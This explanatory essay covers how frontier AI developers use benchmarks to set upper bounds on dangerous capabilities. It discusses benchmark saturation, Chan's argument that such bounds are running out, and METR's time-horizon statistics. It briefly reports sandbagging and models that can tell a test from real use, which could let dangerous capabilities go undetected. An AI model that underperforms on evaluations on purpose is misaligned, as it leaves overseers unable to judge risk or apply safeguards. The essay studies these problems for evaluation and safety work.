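# Running out of benchmarks and the problem of setting upper bounds on frontier AI capabilities

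## What is a capability ceiling, and why do safety decisions rest on one?

A capability ceiling, or upper bound, is a claim that an AI system cannot exceed a stated level of capability under given conditions and with given resources. An example is "This model cannot guide a biology undergraduate through growing a dangerous virus, even with web access and a month of questions." Developers have relied on such claims for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon needs no special safeguards against people who would ask it to.

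The evidence for these claims comes from testing, much of it on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, such as five hundred maths problems with an answer key, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, built a harder one, RE-Bench, from AI research tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, reports in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that language models did roughly as well as the human researchers did in their first two hours.

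Benchmarks become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the top that it no longer separates them or shows where they fail, as when three models get 97, 98 and 98 questions right out of 100. Scores can also be inflated by what researchers call contamination. If someone posts the questions with worked solutions on a forum, and a developer trains its next model on those posts, the model's score partly reflects memory. The term also covers cases where a model looks up answers during the test.

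A score also depends on the tester's effort. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, further training and computing budget. Two basic examples are telling the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting) and drawing many answers and keeping the best (best-of-N). Even well-resourced testers can miss these steps. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in an October 2024 entry on its policy page that some of its safety evaluations had lacked them.

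Testers cannot measure the most dangerous abilities directly, for example by giving a novice a pathogen and a chatbot. Instead, they use a proxy task, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one, such as answering questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong.

### From test results to decisions

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous ability to required safeguards. Each level is called a capability threshold. A typical threshold is "can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon". According to Painter, METR developed the idea in early 2023 with advisers including Paul Christiano, and companies then wrote their own versions. Up to 20 companies had promised to do so by February 2025, under commitments that began at a summit in Seoul. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare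 and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

The developer names an ability it is not yet ready to handle and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, stronger safeguards must be in place before the work goes further. Otherwise, ordinary safeguards are enough. Painter saw a political advantage in this conditional form, since people who disagree about the pace of AI progress can accept the same policy. Someone who thinks the dangerous abilities are decades away loses nothing by agreeing, because the stronger safeguards are required only if a model has those abilities, though both sides do have to trust the tests.

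Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says this first version matched levels of capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next set in place in time. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold if the stricter ASL-3 safeguards were ready. It also allowed deployment under the ordinary ASL-2 standard if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which is a capability ceiling with a margin added.

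Anthropic had already changed how it would establish that margin. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the 2023 version relied on tests specified in advance and a sixfold buffer for further scaling. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a requirement to argue affirmatively that a model is far enough from the thresholds, reasoning that preset tests could miss new risks or raise concern too early.

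OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. Google DeepMind, whose Frontier Safety Framework dates from May 2024, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs "early warning" evaluations meant to identify a model before it reaches one. Under each framework, a developer that finds its model is below the threshold can continue with the protections it already has.

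### One threshold, followed through

The High threshold for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how much happens between a threshold's wording and the decision based on it. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

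A model reaches High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the novice could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The threshold therefore concerns what a person could achieve in the real world with the model.

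The tests are narrower. OpenAI divides the process of creating a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and domain experts have written evaluations of whether a model can supply critical information at each stage. Other tests check whether the model can work directly with relevant tools, such as by ordering precursor materials online. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available software around it. Each automated evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High.

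The results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders. If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it recommends safeguards. If it is unsure, it can call for a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to draw dangerous help from the model, or running a laboratory study. If the automated scores are below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A model can therefore be released without the special safeguards because it got enough questions wrong.

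That decision rests on two inferences. Low scores have to mean that a novice would get little useful help, and little useful help has to mean that an attack becomes no more likely. The framework itself gives outside readers few ways to check either inference. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations. OpenAI refers readers to its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but Painter doubted that such reports always argue for an upper bound. He thought a company could easily slip into an exploratory account of what a model can do. He wanted companies to claim, more specifically, that testers had set harder and harder tasks until the model began to fail, and so had bounded its ability from above.

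### Why failure proves less than success

A model that writes a working exploit for a piece of software has shown that it can, but one that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, different tools, a larger budget or more attempts.

A model can do a task if it succeeds under at least one set of conditions that a user could realistically arrange, including prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget. It cannot do the task if it fails under all of them. One genuine success is therefore enough to prove that a model can do a task, though a memorised answer or a trick played on the scorer doesn't count. No number of failures can prove that it cannot, because testers can try only a small part of the possible conditions, and each better technique that someone invents adds more.

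A model that fails badly after weeks of skilled effort is much less likely to have an ability than one that fails after an afternoon. At some point it becomes reasonable to believe that the model lacks the ability, though how reasonable depends on how well the testers searched. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", yet it allows a decision of no further action based on low scores. OpenAI says it builds the uncertainty into its assessments and reassesses when elicitation techniques improve. In practice this means adding an allowance to a lower bound and treating the sum as an upper bound, and the size of the allowance is a judgement call. When Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024, it acknowledged that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the gap below a threshold should be.

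A model may also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI lists this behaviour, called sandbagging, among the risks it is researching, since it would undermine the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment as a result.

Success on a rule-in evaluation would show that a model has reached a threshold, while failure on a rule-out evaluation is meant to show that it has not. A good rule-out task is an early step that the harm requires, because a model that cannot do that step cannot complete the whole process. Passing it proves little. A good rule-in task is close to the harm itself, and failing it narrowly is poor evidence of safety. Failing an easy task rules out a harder one only if the harder task depends on it, since current abilities are what Bengio and colleagues call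 "jagged". Systems can answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in a picture.

A model can fall between the two verdicts, with a capability neither ruled out nor confirmed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared on 1 September, 25 days later, that the model had met the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it could discover unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction.

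A developer's response in that interval depends on where its framework puts the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2024 rule required the company to show that a model was far from the threshold, so an unresolved case called for the stricter safeguards. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues record that several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. A policy that required evidence of that capability before adding safeguards would have treated the same models as safe.

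### A bound on ability and a bound on risk

Showing that a model lacks an ability is different from showing that it is unlikely to cause harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer by Carter Musheno published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares each harmful outcome to a gate at a certain height and each actor to someone who has already built part of a ladder. The rungs are money, expertise, materials and access. A model adds some rungs, and whether the actor can then reach the gate depends on how many they already had. A model that poses little risk when a novice uses it can therefore pose a good deal when a well-equipped laboratory does.

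CSIS cites two results that show how widely measures of AI capability can differ. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI help had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. The protocol results alone would suggest a higher risk than the laboratory trial supports. But the null result comes from one trial of older models under particular conditions, so it doesn't rule out an effect under other conditions.

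A true ceiling on a model's ability limits the risk that the model adds. If nobody can get the model to do a harmful task by any available means, it does not matter who is using it or whether someone has stolen it. Refusals, monitoring and restricted access can also lower the risk from a model that is able to do the task, and OpenAI notes that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. But a claim that safeguards lower the risk needs evidence about the safeguards and the people trying to get around them, as well as evidence about the model.

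### Why inability came first

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The practice comes from other safety-critical industries, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) takes aviation and nuclear power as its standard of rigour. A reactor operator, for example, might have to show with test data that the cooling system would keep working if a pump failed. An inability argument is a safety case based on the model being unable to cause the harm in question.

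In February 2025 Painter described this as the safety case then in use. He said that models did not yet have dangerous abilities, or not reliably enough, rather than that developers had contained those abilities. In April OpenAI similarly wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, and that its evaluations had shown that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity.

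Starting there made sense because in 2023 and 2024 models failed most of the relevant tests, many by a margin wide enough to tolerate imprecise measurement. When Anthropic acknowledged the missing elicitation techniques in 2024, it could also say that it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. If the model had been close to a threshold, the same omission might have changed the decision.

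The argument from inability was also easier to make, because the developer did not have to build anything. To argue from safeguards, a company needs refusals that withstand deliberate attempts to break them, monitoring that catches whatever gets through, and security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model, and it has to measure how well each of these works. Painter mentioned being told that a start-up of 30 people might have to halt its research and put everyone on security to meet the proposed requirements. A single finding of inability addresses both misuse and theft, and it can also address the risk that a model causes harm of its own accord. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still allows an early safety case for that last risk to "rely heavily on capability limitations", with other evidence added as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

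The inability argument is convenient only while models keep failing. In that 2025 talk, Painter warned that it was becoming harder to make for almost every kind of threat, since models might soon saturate even tasks that take a researcher a full working day. The difficulty affected an actual decision in February 2026, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Anthropic added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

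## What is the argument that benchmarks are running out?

In April 2026 Lawrence Chan, a researcher then at METR, argued that developers were losing the means to show what their models cannot do. He was writing in a personal capacity. Safety frameworks justify the release of a model partly by pointing to an upper bound, he observed, and the tests behind those bounds had become too easy. His argument has four premises:

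1. Fixed tests supplied the upper bounds. A developer could point to tasks that its model failed and infer a limit from them.
2. Frontier models now pass most of those tests.
3. Harder tests cost more and take longer to build, so models may saturate a new one before it is finished.
4. The other ways of judging a model are slow, or outsiders have little reason to trust them.

If all four hold, a developer deciding whether to release a model will often have no test result that sets an upper bound on what the model can do.

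Fixed tests supplied the upper bounds on AI capabilities, but setting bounds this way was already getting harder in early 2025. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had gone from very hard to nearly solved in about a year. Researchers then built harder tests for agents (models that work through a task with tools), and for a while low scores on those tests could still support an upper bound.

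Whether models now pass "most" tests depends on which tests one counts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites work by Akhtar and colleagues, who found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. That is less than most, and it gives little evidence about the tests that safety frameworks use. Chan relied on two cases closer to real decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved over 80% of METR's tasks, and it saturated the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out the next level of danger in earlier models. These cases come from only two organisations, but people had used the tests to set upper bounds on models' capabilities.

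Chan found a drawback in each alternative to benchmarks. It takes months to run experiments on how much AI helps people, forecasters may not know the field, and outsiders may distrust a developer's survey of its own staff. He had more hope for outside reviewers with access to company secrets, but thought such efforts were at an early stage. An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the risk report.

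### What a harder test costs

Chan's cost example uses METR's tests, which grade each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR pays people to do the task and times them, which researchers call human baselining. If METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and timed two people on every task, it would need 3,200 hours of specialist work. Chan thought that these baselines would "easily" cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

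The hours are right, but the million-dollar estimate looks high. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, 3,200 hours cost $160,000, which is the same order of magnitude as the roughly $100,000 that GPQA cost. To reach a million dollars, METR would have to pay over $312 an hour or pay for many more hours than the example contains. Failed attempts and specialists who charge well above the minimum may explain some of the gap, but Chan did not break the figure down.

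His point about the trend still holds after the correction. The cost of baselines for a fixed number of tasks is proportional to the tasks' length, so it doubles each time models become able to do tasks twice as long. Lee assumes this happens every six or seven months. Even at METR's minimum rate, three doublings would raise the cost from $160,000 to $1.28 million, for tasks of 256 hours, within about 21 months. That would exceed Chan's million dollars.

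A million dollars is still a small sum to the companies whose models METR tests, but programmers may be harder to find than money. A 32-hour task takes four working days, which a programmer might fit into a week off, whereas a 160-hour task takes four weeks. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks that long, because many would have to quit their jobs to do them.

Time is a separate constraint, but a smaller one than the 3,200 hours suggest, because a hundred people working at once could finish the work in a week. Designing and checking the tasks is harder to speed up. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, estimated in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that one good suite of tests can take a small research team several months. It gave the example of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects. Researchers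 later found that many of the problems were underspecified or impossible, and skilled engineers had to check them by hand to produce a corrected version.

But one outside contributor to METR's tests said he wrote a roughly 20-hour task in less than 20 hours, and that most of his effort went into meeting METR's format requirements and managing the person who tried the task out. This suggests that procedure causes some of the delay, though one volunteer's task is weak evidence of how fast anyone could produce 50.

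### The forecast for mid-2027

Chan thought it likely that by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier systems, provided that AI progress continued at its current rate.

Chan's forecast is also narrower than the phrase "running out of benchmarks" suggests. It leaves open whether someone could build a test in 2027 that does rule something out, and it doesn't cover evidence other than benchmark scores. To refute it, someone would need an old test that models still fail and that tracks a dangerous ability closely enough for failure to rule that ability out. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a test that meets only the first condition. Models see the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, with its manual, and have to say at which step each part is first used. The best models scored around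 40%, which leaves plenty of headroom (the part of a test that the best models still fail), but that score doesn't show that a model cannot help to make a weapon.

### Earlier warnings

In November 2024, companies and governments were writing tests into their safety rules. Apollo Research warned in an essay that month that they overestimated how many good tests existed and underestimated how long new ones took to make. It called the shortfall the "evals gap" ("evals" is short for evaluations). Existing tests could only spot-check a field such as biological risk, and some that the safety rules called for did not exist yet. The gap would tend to widen, because a more capable model can do more kinds of things, and each needs a more elaborate test.

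Apollo was nonetheless optimistic that more money, people and time could close the gap. It recommended funding the development of tests as well as running them, since running them is often only a small fraction of the total effort, perhaps 10%. It also expected developers to make high-stakes decisions with whatever tests they had at the time.

Two months later, in January 2025, Chan said in *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety. The article's example was LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology published in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting faulty laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts reached with internet access. Chan expected companies to stop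 claiming that a model cannot do dangerous things and to claim instead that it cannot do them while people are watching it very closely. He said the field was "not at all" ready for that change.

Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops tests of such safeguards, predicted in the same article that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

Shlegeris's forecast about inability arguments in general had the right direction but was too early. He was roughly right about biology, given the models that developers released with extra safeguards in 2025. In other areas, the argument lasted longer. Anthropic still relied on it for automated AI research in its February 2026 risk report, though its support was weakening. METR examined that report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion.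 In cybersecurity, OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached its Critical threshold came about 20 months after the prediction.

An inability argument can fail because the model turns out to have the dangerous ability, or because the developer loses its evidence that the model lacks it. The prediction does not distinguish between the two. Transformer attributed the coming failure mainly to growth in the abilities themselves. In biology in 2025, however, developers lost the evidence when they could not rule out the ability, though they had not found that their models had it.

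### Four claims that need separating

Chan's argument runs together four claims that call for different evidence and different remedies.

**The claim that the tests are saturated** is about particular tests at a particular date, and a harder test can reverse it. For safety, it matters more when a test stops ruling out danger, which can happen well before models saturate it. Transformer reported that models reached human-expert level on GPQA within a year of its release in 2023, while Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, argues that they saturated it only in the winter of 2025. They can both be right, because a model can match experts and still get questions wrong. A developer that had used GPQA to show that its model knew less science than an expert would have lost that upper bound at the earlier date.

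**Testing cannot set an upper bound.** A model that fails a test may still be able to do the task, and this problem exists even when the test is far from saturated. Apollo Research wrote in 2024 that testers had no principled way to measure how hard they had tried, and no way to set an upper bound on a model's capabilities by testing it. It compared the problem to jailbreaks, the tricks users find to get a model to answer harmful requests. Developers search for these before a release, yet users had found new ones within hours or days of almost every recent launch. Bengio and colleagues add that performance depends heavily on the specific examples and prompts in a test, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

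If "bound" means proof, this claim is true, but it was also true in 2023, so it can't explain why the problem became pressing in 2026. The problem became pressing because models no longer fail tests by a wide enough margin to make up for a tester's oversights. A harder test can restore some of that margin, but it can't supply proof. A commenter in *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a discussion of Apollo's essay, similarly argued that better tests might show that a risk is acceptably low in more fields, but that black-box tests, which observe only a model's inputs and outputs, have fundamental limits.

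**The replacements come too late.** A good test may be possible but arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. This claim depends on how fast people can build tests and how fast AI improves, and either could change. The clearest supporting example is MirrorCode, a benchmark built by Epoch AI and METR that asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing the source code. Its lead developer, Tom Adamczewski, meant it to be very hard, but models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. However, AI may also speed up test building. Adamczewski guessed that AI tools had about doubled his own speed in building MirrorCode, though he warned that people estimate such gains badly.

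**Accurate tests will eventually stop being reassuring.** Chan pointed out that people searching for better tests are assuming that the models are not yet very dangerous. If AI keeps improving, that assumption will eventually be false, and an accurate test will then show that the models are very dangerous.

Only this last claim concerns the models themselves. A free, instant and perfectly accurate test would eliminate saturation, doubts about the testers' effort and late delivery. But if a model could guide a novice through making a virus, the test would show it. The test would still find an upper bound on the model's capabilities, but that bound would be too high to justify releasing the model with ordinary safeguards.

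OpenAI faced both situations with Astra. At first, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability, so it lacked an upper bound. Once it found that capability, no further benchmark could have restored the argument that the model was safe because it was incapable, and OpenAI needed evidence about its safeguards instead.

### Objections and replies

Several people answered Chan by proposing tests that would be harder for models to exhaust. One proposal was to use problems that nobody has solved, such as open questions in mathematics. Another respondent thought that if researchers have to test AI on things people have failed to do, then AI has already caught up with everything people do reliably and measurably.

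Two replies limit that conclusion. One is that the list of conditions should include "cheaply", because there may still be many tasks that people can do and models cannot, but that have become expensive to turn into a test. The other is that proving theorems resembles chess or Go, where a player uses intuition to search a fairly simple space, so computers could surpass people at it while remaining far behind in messier work. The respondent accepted this and suggested that at some point it makes more sense to try a model on a real job that needs doing anyway than to build another benchmark.

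*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) develops that idea. It recommends giving an agent enough resources to get past incidental obstacles, and letting people step in when something irrelevant blocks it, such as a web form designed to keep out bots. The paper's stated aim is to find the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve, by which it means the best performance that testers can bring about. For a safety framework this is still a lower bound, since a better-equipped tester might get more. Such trials are good at revealing abilities that benchmarks miss, but as with any other test, a failure doesn't prove that the agent lacks the ability.

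Other respondents suggested video games, or a simulated company that a model has to run for as long as it can. Profit has no fixed maximum, so models cannot saturate a test scored by profit in the usual way, and researchers can keep ranking them. But to rule out dangerous capabilities, someone would still have to show how much simulated profit corresponds to a dangerous level of ability.

Epoch AI's benchmark builders object more generally to the premise about cost. Adamczewski accepts that tests are getting more expensive, but thinks their value may rise as fast, since knowing what a system can do matters more when the system is powerful. A team with the only unsaturated test would have something very valuable. Burnham suggests judging spending on benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. He also notes that models have made sudden leaps before, around GPT-4 and again with the first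 reasoning models, and that people responded by inventing harder tests.

This argument is persuasive about money but less so about time, because a buyer who will pay any price still has to wait for the test. Burnham's answer is to release a few of the hardest tasks as a trial and drop the project if models solve them. Builders would then avoid spending half a year on a test that is obsolete when it appears. But a few tasks support a weaker upper bound on capabilities than a large set does, and a dropped project leaves the developer with no bound.

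Burnham also says that a benchmark is still worth having even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. That is true for anyone tracking what AI can do. But a developer hoping to show that its model is below a threshold instead gets evidence that the model can do the tasks.

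## Why does a nearly perfect score leave a model's limit unknown?

Testers find the upper limit of a model's ability from the tasks it fails. If a model can add two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones, its limit lies between the two. If it can do both, the tester knows only that its limit is higher. A model that barely manages three-digit sums gets the same perfect score as one that can do calculus.

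Psychologists who design exams describe this formally with item response theory, which puts people and questions on a single scale. A person has an ability θ (theta) and a question has a difficulty b. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty and to 95% when it is three units higher. Researchers apply the same idea to AI models, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a version of it to compare models across many benchmarks.

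Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks, all of difficulty 0. The best estimate of its ability, θ, is the value that makes its actual score most likely. This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Ten successes and ten failures give ln(1), or 0. Eighteen successes and two failures give ln(9), or about 2.2.

The uncertainty depends on how evenly the results are split between successes and failures. If p is the share of tasks solved, the standard error is 1/√(20 × p × (1 − p)), and a 95% range extends about two standard errors either way. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so the range widens as the score rises above one half. The last column of this table shows what the test implies about a harder task (difficulty 4) if the model's true ability is at the top of the range.

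| Tasks solved, of 20 | Estimated ability | 95% range | Chance of solving a task of difficulty 4, at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.9 to 0.9 | 4% |
| 18 | 2.2 | 0.7 to 3.7 | 42% |
| 19 | 2.9 | 0.9 to 5.0 | 72% |
| 20 | none | above 1.8 | up to 100% |

If the harder task is dangerous, a developer whose model solved ten tasks can fairly argue that the model would rarely succeed at it. If the model solved 18, the developer can't make that argument, because the results are compatible with a 42% chance of success on the harder task. The test can then no longer rule out the danger, even though the model still fails a tenth of the test.

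A perfect score gives no best estimate of a model's ability, because calculating one means dividing by the number of failures, which is zero. It still gives a lower limit. A model with an ability of 1.8 has an 86% chance of passing each task and would pass all 20 only 5% of the time, so a tester can reject lower abilities with 95% confidence. But the score gives no upper limit, because a perfect score only becomes more likely as ability rises, and at an ability of 50 it is almost certain.

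The table overstates the test's precision because the standard-error formula is a poor approximation near the top of the scale. An exact calculation for 19 successes gives an upper limit of about 6.7 instead of 5.0.

More tasks of the same difficulty would not help much. If the model solved 200 out of 200, the lower limit would rise from 1.8 to 4.2, but there would still be no upper limit. Twenty tasks of difficulty 4 would help far more, provided the model failed some of them. If it solved ten, its estimated ability would be 4, give or take 0.88, which is as precise as the estimate in the first row of the table.

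The failures also have to be genuine. If the answer keys were wrong for the two tasks that a model failed, its real score was 18 out of 18, and the upper limit of 3.7 came entirely from the test writer's mistakes. The theory assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true of current models because their abilities are so uneven.

Akhtar and colleagues also found, in their study of 60 benchmarks, that hiding the test data did not protect benchmarks from saturation. Secrecy can stop a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't make the questions harder.

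### Measuring difficulty in hours

METR uses a similar formula for its best-known measurements, with each task's difficulty measured by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

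As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times that people needed to complete it. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR then runs each model on each task several times, marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits this curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

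The time a person needs is t, and the model's 50% horizon is h. In the exam formula, the logarithm of h replaces ability and the logarithm of t replaces difficulty. The extra number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, so a model with a four-hour horizon has odds of one to two, or a 33% chance, on an eight-hour task.

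A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It also completes some longer tasks, so even a precisely measured horizon is not a ceiling. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can retry a task would succeed more often on the mixed third than the 50% figure suggests, though retrying would help little with the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

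The quality of the estimate depends heavily on how many long tasks the suite contains. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so METR estimated how long the others would take them.

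The additional long tasks gave METR a tighter upper limit. On the old suite, METR estimated a horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with an upper limit of 21 hours. On the new suite, the estimate rose to 5.3 hours, but the upper limit fell to 12 hours because there were more tasks that the model could fail.

### Claude Opus 4.6 reaches the end of the suite

The improvement lasted about three weeks, until METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February. METR's corrected estimate for that model is 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark and says she does not take the specific number literally.

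Comparing that interval with earlier ones shows which bound has become less certain. The first four rows come from METR's January figures, and a correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
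| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The lower limit is roughly half the estimate in every row. The upper limit is about twice the estimate until Opus 4.6, when it jumps to more than five times the estimate. METR could still say with some confidence what Opus 4.6 could do, but it had very little evidence about what the model could not do.

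METR calculates its intervals by drawing a new set of tasks at random from the suite, with some tasks repeated and others left out, and fitting the curve again. It does this many times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. A model whose horizon is near the middle of the suite's range of task lengths fails many tasks, so every draw includes plenty of failures. When a model fails only a few of the longest tasks, some draws leave out most of those failures, and the fitted horizon rises sharply. No draw can lower the horizon as much, because the suite has many shorter tasks that the model solved.

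Lee quotes David Rein of METR as warning that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." This noise makes it hard to tell whether progress has sped up. Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but some of the apparent gain could be due to chance.

METR's interval for this one model is wider than the range its own forecaster, Cotra, gave in January for the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. That whole range fits inside the interval for a model that already existed in February.

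### What the choice of curve can and cannot settle

In March 2026, METR examined how much its time-horizon estimates depended on its modelling choices. It had just corrected a penalty in the fitting procedure that made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models. The analysis focused on Opus 4.6 because that model was closest to completing the task suite, so the assumptions affected its estimate most.

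When METR altered its data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Models occasionally fail tasks that ought to be trivial, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently throughout, which raises the predicted success rate on the longest tasks. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little data to lower those predictions.

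METR also tried other kinds of curve, which changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. When it then left out the tasks whose text and solutions are public, about 15% of the suite, the estimate dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the five public tasks in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. If so, a few tasks that the model happened to be good at added almost five hours to its estimated horizon.

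The human times are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have times that are too high, just as the top scorer in a class is more likely to have had a lucky day. The errors therefore tend to inflate the horizons of the best models.

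To estimate how much noise in the task times had raised the horizon, METR added more noise, measured the further rise, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave an estimated horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, or 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks. METR put little weight on the exact figures, since adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A cruder check lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15% by treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task.

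Most of these changes lower the central estimate for Opus 4.6, but they don't establish an upper limit. METR concluded that the choice of tasks was a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis, and reanalysis can't show whether the model would fail on long tasks it never attempted.

The difficulty becomes obvious when the same curve is used to estimate how long a task can be if the model has only a small chance of success. Small chances matter if an attacker can try many times. METR's formula for the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon (h) of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which imply a β of about 0.6. At p = 5%, the formula gives roughly 1,700 hours, or more than ten months of full-time work. With the altered data, in which the model gets all the very short tasks right, it gives about 200 hours.

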